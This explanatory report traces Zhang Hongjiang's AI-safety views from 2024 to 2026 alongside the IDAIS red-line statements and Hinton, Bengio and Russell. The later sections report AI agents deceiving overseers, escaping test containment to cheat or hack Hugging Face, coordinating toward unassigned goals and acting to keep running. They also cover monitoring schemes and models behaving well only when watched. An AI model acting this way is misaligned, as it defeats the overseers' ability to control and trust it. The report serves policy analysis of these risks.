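In China, the headline of Tsinghua AIR's account named Hinton, Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin, its dean. The short English version described the event as China's first high-level closed-door forum on AI security but did not list the red lines. The statement's Chinese title translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", and that name was remembered better than BAAI's role. *"AI教父"辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制* (古, 2025), written for the news site Huanqiu, looked back on the "Beijing consensus" and credited Hinton, Yao, Russell and Bengio, with no mention of Zhang Hongjiang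 or BAAI.

### Venice

The third meeting took place from 5 to 8 September 2024 in Venice, at the Casa dei Tre Oci, which belongs to the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. Hinton took part remotely, as Tobin reported in the New York Times. FAR.AI wrote in its release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), that he joined forces with the others "during the event", which could suggest that he was in Venice. The release on the Beijing meeting uses similar language, so it is weak evidence that he travelled there. Zhang and BAAI's director, Wang Zhongyuan, signed the Venice statement, but the published accounts do not show that Zhang attended in person.

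The task in Venice was to make the lines set in Beijing enforceable. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University who signed all three statements, told Tobin there was no plan for a sudden emergency. If a model began to improve itself, she asked, "who are you going to call?" The signatories proposed an international body where national safety authorities would work together. It would make sure each country registered its models, required developers to disclose information about them and set tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response agreed in advance).

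Their second proposal was a safety assurance framework based on early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. For self-copying, a regulator might set the threshold at a model that can find its own weights in a sealed test environment and run them on another machine. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, open to inspection, that the design has a low probability of causing harm. States could require independent experts to approve the case before any further training or release. Monitoring would continue after release, and a system would shut down safely if someone ran it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

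This gives regulators a defined point at which to act before a breach, which the Beijing text lacked. It does not settle what counts as a breach, and the signatories acknowledged that the world still needed more scientific consensus on the red lines.

The signatories also asked for independent funds for safety and verification research, which would eventually grow to a third of AI research and development. One aim was to let a state check a developer's safety claims without seeing its secrets. Possible methods included outside audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips. They said only that such methods might one day let states check each other's claims too, so a treaty could not yet have relied on them.

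Futurism complained that the Venice statement was strong on remedies but relatively vague about the risks and how they would come about. The criticism is fair for a reader who has only the Venice text, because the signatories named loss of human control and malicious use but relied on the Beijing statement for the details.

Gardels, who co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting, by contrast called the outcome the first consensus of its kind between leading scientists from East and West, although many of the same people had signed the two earlier statements. He wrote that only "disinterested scientists" could correct the momentum of the big technology companies, but the signatories included Zhipu's chief scientist, an Anthropic researcher and Zhang, a venture investor.

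### Whether anyone could enforce the lines, and their influence in China

One objection to these lines is that nobody can enforce them, because the statements are not binding. AI Safety in China pointed out that Zhipu and ByteDance had not committed themselves to any concrete measures by letting their people sign. Zhipu did go further in May 2024, when it became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges made at a summit in Seoul. But according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled those pledges by the following year, and compliance was also patchy in the rest of the world. Sheehan thought that competition between the United States and China made any binding agreement on the most advanced systems "a long shot", and he told Tobin that each side feared the other would "zoom ahead" if it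 slowed down for safety.

The Beijing signatories had anticipated some of this. They wrote that keeping systems within the lines "is possible" but would take a concerted effort on both regulation and technology, and they relied mainly on access to markets for enforcement. That could influence a company that wants to sell its models around the world, but it would have much less effect on a military programme or a laboratory that keeps its best system for its own use. It is also weak between the two countries that matter most, because each already keeps out some of the other's AI products and suppliers.

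A second objection is that AI systems were already crossing the lines. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in the Carnegie study *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI of systems that deceived people to reach a goal, pretended to share human values or got around oversight. The IDAIS signatories also warned of such behaviour in Shanghai in July 2025. These cases come closest to the line on deception, but they do not clearly cross it, since a system would have to mislead its overseers *consistently* about the other lines. This is more a flaw in the line than a reassurance, because a system that did cross it would look safe, and researchers catch only the systems that fail to deceive them.

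The statements may have had more effect on Chinese institutions than on AI systems. Zhang Ya-Qin claimed in FAR.AI's Venice release that many governments, including China's, had used them to form policy. The Carnegie study offers some support for this, treating the Oxford statement as one of several international influences on the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association, a network of existing institutions including BAAI, debuted in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

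The document presented at its launch, which Singer and colleagues reprint, calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for early-warning thresholds, as the Venice statement does. It also calls for the world to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The Beijing signatories had wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", and the Chinese version of the launch document also uses the word for "distribution". Its drafters very probably consulted the IDAIS texts.

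The language reappeared at the launch because the hosts were institutes led by Yao and Xue Lan, who had both signed the Beijing and Venice statements. The signatories had carried their ideas into a body with government support, but this is not evidence that they had persuaded the government. Chinese officials had also used some of this language before the Oxford statement came out. A science ministry committee chaired by Xue called in 2021 for AI to stay under human control, and Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the principle in October 2023.

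Singer and colleagues think Beijing backed the association mainly to have a place in international discussions. As of June 2025, the association appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and it did not test Chinese models.

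## Agreement and difference from 2024 to 2026

After the Beijing meeting of March 2024, Zhang mostly explained his views in solo interviews or at events where he did not share a stage with Hinton, Bengio or Russell. He is not known to have debated any of the three in these years, so any comparison relies on separate remarks. Judging by those remarks, he agrees with them about deception and the need for outside supervision. He and Bengio emphasize different things about agents, and in 2024 he plainly disagreed with Russell about whether today's kind of model leads to AGI.

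### What Zhang said about safety in 2024

The headline of a June 2024 Financial Times interview, *AI systems should never be able to deceive humans* (2024), is the shortest version of Zhang's position. The newspaper called him one of China's leading advocates of AI safeguards and described international collaboration as his main theme. The headline is broader than the narrow red line on deception that he had signed in March, and taken literally would even rule out a program that bluffs at poker. Zhang probably didn't mean that, but deception was clearly a central worry, and he returned to it in late 2025.

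Russell explained more fully at a forum in Hong Kong why anyone would start from a list of prohibitions, according to *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety* (Gu, 2025). He said a general-purpose system can go wrong in so many ways that it is hard to write down what "safe" means, but people can write down some things they definitely don't want a system to do.

Zhang argued for more spending on safety at a Beijing panel in March 2024. An audience member asked about Altman's reported plan to raise $7 trillion for the chip industry. According to Bit Wise's translation, Zhang thought the figure was a reasonable extrapolation and that developers might need even more. He was relying on the scaling law, the observation that models improve as developers increase their size, training data and computing power. So he wanted safety to get a larger share of a fast-growing budget, and he did not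 ask anyone to slow the growth.

By September 2026 his emphasis had changed. He told Yicai Global that developers should put more effort into testing models for reliability and security, rather than into extending what the models can do.

In 2024, Zhang defended open models mainly on scientific grounds. He argued that researchers had not yet settled basic questions of method and architecture, and that open source let them examine and discuss each other's work. Xue Lan, the policy scholar beside him, added that people who intend harm will find a way to do it with either open or closed models. Neither man dealt with the objection that a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after publishing it.

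### The Shanghai and London statements

The Venice statement of September 2024 is the last IDAIS text that Zhang is known to have signed. The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. An unofficial copy of the IDAIS website lists 32 signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Zhang Ya-Qin, but not Zhang Hongjiang or anyone else from BAAI. The most likely explanation is the change of hosts, since the local partners this time were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. His absence is not evidence that he objected to the text.

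The Shanghai signatories were mainly concerned with deception. They wrote that some AI systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' attempts to control them. They made three recommendations:

- Developers should have to evaluate advanced models, have testers attack them, and monitor them both before and after release.
- Countries should agree on red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards.
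- Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, instead of adding safeguards afterwards.

Bengio took part remotely, according to 古. Hinton attended, but his best-known public exchange in China that summer was an on-stage dialogue with Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than with Zhang.

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The full text of its London Declaration is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the declaration, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Neither account mentions Zhang Hongjiang, and whether he signed is unconfirmed.

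In London the main subject was misuse. The signatories warned that people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, and that some damage was now likely. They wanted governments and developers to set thresholds for models' hacking ability. A model above the threshold would be tested before release, and the developer would delay the release if necessary. Trusted defenders would get early access so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. The signatories wanted a legal compact to establish these rules because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough.

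They were particularly worried about open-weight models, because a release can't be undone and users routinely bypass the safeguards. One of the few remedies they could offer was to remove dangerous biological data from the training set so that the model never learns it. They also asked governments to protect the most dangerous data on pathogens, because someone who has such data can still train the model on it later.

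Zhang's call for certification fits well with testing before release. He differs from the London signatories in emphasis, since he had stressed that outsiders can inspect an open model and they stressed that nobody can recall one. Both points are true, but the second matters more for a model with dangerous abilities, because an inspector who finds a serious fault after release can warn people but can't remove the copies.

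Zhang is also not known to have shared a session with Hinton, Bengio or Russell at BAAI's 2024 or 2025 conferences. The question remains open for the 2026 conference.

### The positions side by side

| Question | Zhang Hongjiang | Hinton, Bengio or Russell | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why might models deceive? | Training for rewards can teach them to lie | Bengio gives much the same cause | Agreement |
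| Can developers regulate themselves? | No; countries need joint supervision | Bengio and Russell signed a call for a legal compact | Agreement |
| Are open-weight models safe to release? | Easier to inspect; certify every model | Bengio and Russell signed a warning that release is irreversible | Difference of emphasis |
| Should developers build agents? | A business opportunity that needs testing | Bengio wants non-agentic systems to guard them | Difference of emphasis |
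| Do larger models of the current type lead to AGI? | Yes, in 2024; more open to other designs by 2025 | Russell called them one piece of the puzzle | Real disagreement in 2024 |
| Should AI care for people like a mother? | Not known to have addressed it | Hinton says yes | No comparison possible |

### Agents

In September 2025 Zhang spoke about the spread of agents at the Inclusion Conference on the Bund, a technology event in Shanghai. Richard Sutton, who had shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, said there that fears about AI were exaggerated. Neither was responding to the other. Sutton's view conflicts with Hinton's and Bengio's at least as much as with Zhang's, so the disagreements in these years were not simply between Chinese and Western researchers.

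That December, the journalist and publisher Jany Hejuan Zhao interviewed Zhang and Hinton separately for the same conference, T-EDGE, and both discussed AI agents. Zhang thought 2026 might be the year when better reasoning made agents truly capable, and he advised entrepreneurs to concentrate on them (zhangxinyue, 2025, *World Models Are Now a Strategic Battleground, Says Zhang Hongjiang*). Hinton defined an agent as an AI that can act in the world, for instance by buying things with its user's credit card. He called such systems "obviously a lot more worrisome" than those that only make suggestions (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*).

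Zhang's starkest warning in his interview was that superintelligence would eliminate work itself, whereas earlier technologies had destroyed some jobs but created more. He discussed a universal basic income and investment accounts for children as ways to share the gains. He also worried that models trained to maximise rewards might learn to lie, and he called keeping them trustworthy a critical technical challenge. Hinton was more concerned that machines cleverer than people would not need them and would take over.

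Hinton proposed a new answer, based on a mother and her baby. In Beijing in 2023 he had lacked a example like this of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. The baby gets its way because evolution has made the mother care about it, and Hinton suggested building the same kind of care into superintelligent systems. He argued that a system that cared about people would not remove that care even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers would not choose to stop loving their children. If one system did turn against people, he thought only other such systems could restrain it.

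Hinton's example of a mother and baby shows that the more intelligent party need not dominate. It doesn't explain how to train such care into a machine or how to tell real care from imitation, a serious gap given how much he worries about deception. Hinton also told Zhao that people would be the babies in this arrangement, not the masters. That is hard to reconcile with the Shanghai statement, which he had signed five months earlier and whose Chinese title calls for "human control".

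Zhang is not known to have replied to Hinton's proposal. At the Beijing panel, he argued against Li Hang that emotion is a kind of reward function that a machine might learn to simulate with enough data. That would make the proposal easier to attempt, but Zhang was discussing whether AI could match human abilities, and a simulated emotion might not restrain the machine.

Bengio's remedy is a "Scientist AI", a system designed to understand the world without pursuing goals in it (Bengio, 2025, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*). It could serve as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating how likely each action was to cause harm before the agent took it. The surrounding software would block the action if the risk was too high. Because the Scientist AI has no stake in the outcome, it should have no reason to help the agent deceive people.

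Bengio presents the approach as a possible path to safe agents, so proposing it doesn't make him an opponent of all agents. A company following Zhang's advice could still build agents and use such a monitor on them. It is harder to know whether anyone can train a monitor good enough to judge a very capable agent without the monitor acquiring goals of its own. Zhang did not mention the proposal in the T-EDGE interview or in his later one with Yicai, so his position on it is unknown.

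### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped the isolated environment in which the company was testing it and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. In a solo interview with Yicai that September, Zhang said the incident might mean that AI had crossed some red lines. He was worried that nobody had designed the model with malicious intent, and that it had worked out its own behaviour without realising the risks. This, rather than the amount of harm, made the incident important to him.

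The Beijing red line on cyberattacks fits most closely, but it concerns the ability to do serious harm, so an intrusion that did limited damage does not establish whether the line was crossed. Zhang was therefore about right to say "may". Even so, an agent that can break into a real platform unaided could well do more damage to a weaker target.

Earlier that month Bengio had published an analysis of the recent incidents on his blog. In some of them, agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. Others had coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. In Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the explanation starts with training:

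1. A model first learns to imitate text written by people, who were pursuing goals when they wrote it. The model picks up those patterns along with the facts.
2. Reinforcement learning then makes rewarded behaviour more likely. It rewards correct answers, completed tasks and responses that human raters approve of.
3. After training, the model goes on behaving as if the rewards were still coming. It searches for actions that are likely to achieve its goals, and a larger model trained for longer searches better.
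4. Some steps help with almost any goal, including staying in operation and gaining control over one's circumstances. A model can therefore behave as if it wanted to survive, although no one gave it that aim.

The raters are a weak point, because a model can please them with flattery or deception. Bengio also expects agents to work together when their goals overlap. He writes that words like "seek" are shorthand for what training produces and imply nothing about consciousness.

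Bengio and Zhang agree that bad behaviour doesn't require a malicious designer, and in December 2025 Zhang had also pointed to rewards as a cause of lying. But they describe the danger differently. Zhang said the July agent had not realised the risks, which suggests that understanding them better might have stopped it. On Bengio's account, an agent that understood its situation better could just be better at getting around the obstacles, unless its training had also changed what it pursued.

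Zhang asked for more testing, while Bengio wants effective governance and a change in how developers train the most advanced models. Both plans require testing, but tests are less reliable if a model can behave well because it is being watched. More testing would also need stronger containment, because the July agent escaped during a test.

### International oversight and the risk of extinction

Zhang told Yicai that the world could not rely on countries or institutions to restrain themselves. He wanted cross-border coordination and supervision that put safety first. He conceded that if one nation paused, another might catch up, but thought zero-sum reasoning was wrong for a technology with such wide effects. "National interests must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival," he said.

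Russell had made a similar appeal in Shanghai in July 2025. According to *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First* (Jin, 2025), he asked developers to put safety ahead of competing to build ever more advanced black boxes, and he hoped to weaken the "arms race mentality". The London signatories likewise said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Zhang and the Western researchers probably agree most firmly on this point, because Zhang repeated it in his own words when he had no joint text to sign.

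Zhang also acknowledged that supervision would be difficult. Altman had proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model at BAAI's 2023 conference. Zhang pointed out that nuclear tests and facilities leave physical traces, which satellites and seismic instruments can detect, whereas an AI model is software. A limited number of state institutions carry out nuclear tests, but companies all over the world develop AI, and they prioritize commercial success.

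Those differences weaken his own appeal somewhat. A government may accept that its interests should yield but still refuse to hold back because it can't check whether its rival is holding back too. Zhang did not tell Yicai who should supervise the companies or what powers the supervisors should have. The Venice signatories had gone further two years earlier by asking for research into ways to verify safety claims.

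Zhang and the London signatories also both cited Chernobyl. Zhang used it to explain why the nuclear industry spends heavily on safety, while the signatories used it to warn that a single disaster can destroy public trust in a technology for decades. These uses are compatible, though the signatories' warning may be more persuasive to companies because it appeals to their own interests.

Zhang and Hinton agree that AI poses a real risk of human extinction. Hinton told BBC radio in December 2024 that he put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent over thirty years, and he discussed the odds with the BBC again in September 2026. Zhang told the Beijing panel in 2024 that AI might lead to human extinction, and in 2026 he spoke of risks to humanity's survival. He gave no probability on either occasion, so it isn't possible to say whether he is more or less alarmed than Hinton.

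### Whether today's models lead to AGI

Zhang and some Western researchers disagreed most clearly about how far large models could go. The moderator in Beijing suggested to Zhang that large models were only one piece of the AGI puzzle, with many others still missing. "This must be what a philosopher said," Zhang replied. Russell had said much the same at BAAI's conference nine months earlier, although the moderator did not name him. Zhang also said that people who expected the current route to reach its limits soon were not real practitioners. He named LeCun as someone he respected but disagreed with.

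His view had softened by December 2025. He told Zhao that scaling brought smaller gains than it had three to five years earlier, though it was still far from its limit and had only just begun for reasoning models. He no longer treated the transformer, the design behind most large models, as the only workable one, and he thought research on world models, including LeCun's, was promising.

Hinton took a middle position in his interview with Zhao. He thought a system could in principle learn how the world works from text alone, citing a language model that learns the moves of a game and forms an internal representation of the board without ever seeing it. But he agreed with LeCun that a system would learn far more efficiently from vision and from handling objects. By then Zhang and Hinton held fairly similar views on this question.

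In September 2026 Zhang pointed out that general-purpose models could now win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad without specialised training. That supports him against Li Hang, who had defended small specialised models in 2024. It also makes his concern about safety more urgent than it would be on Russell's view that AGI still needs several unknown discoveries, which might leave time to prepare. If AGI mostly needs more chips and data, companies can get closer to it by buying them.
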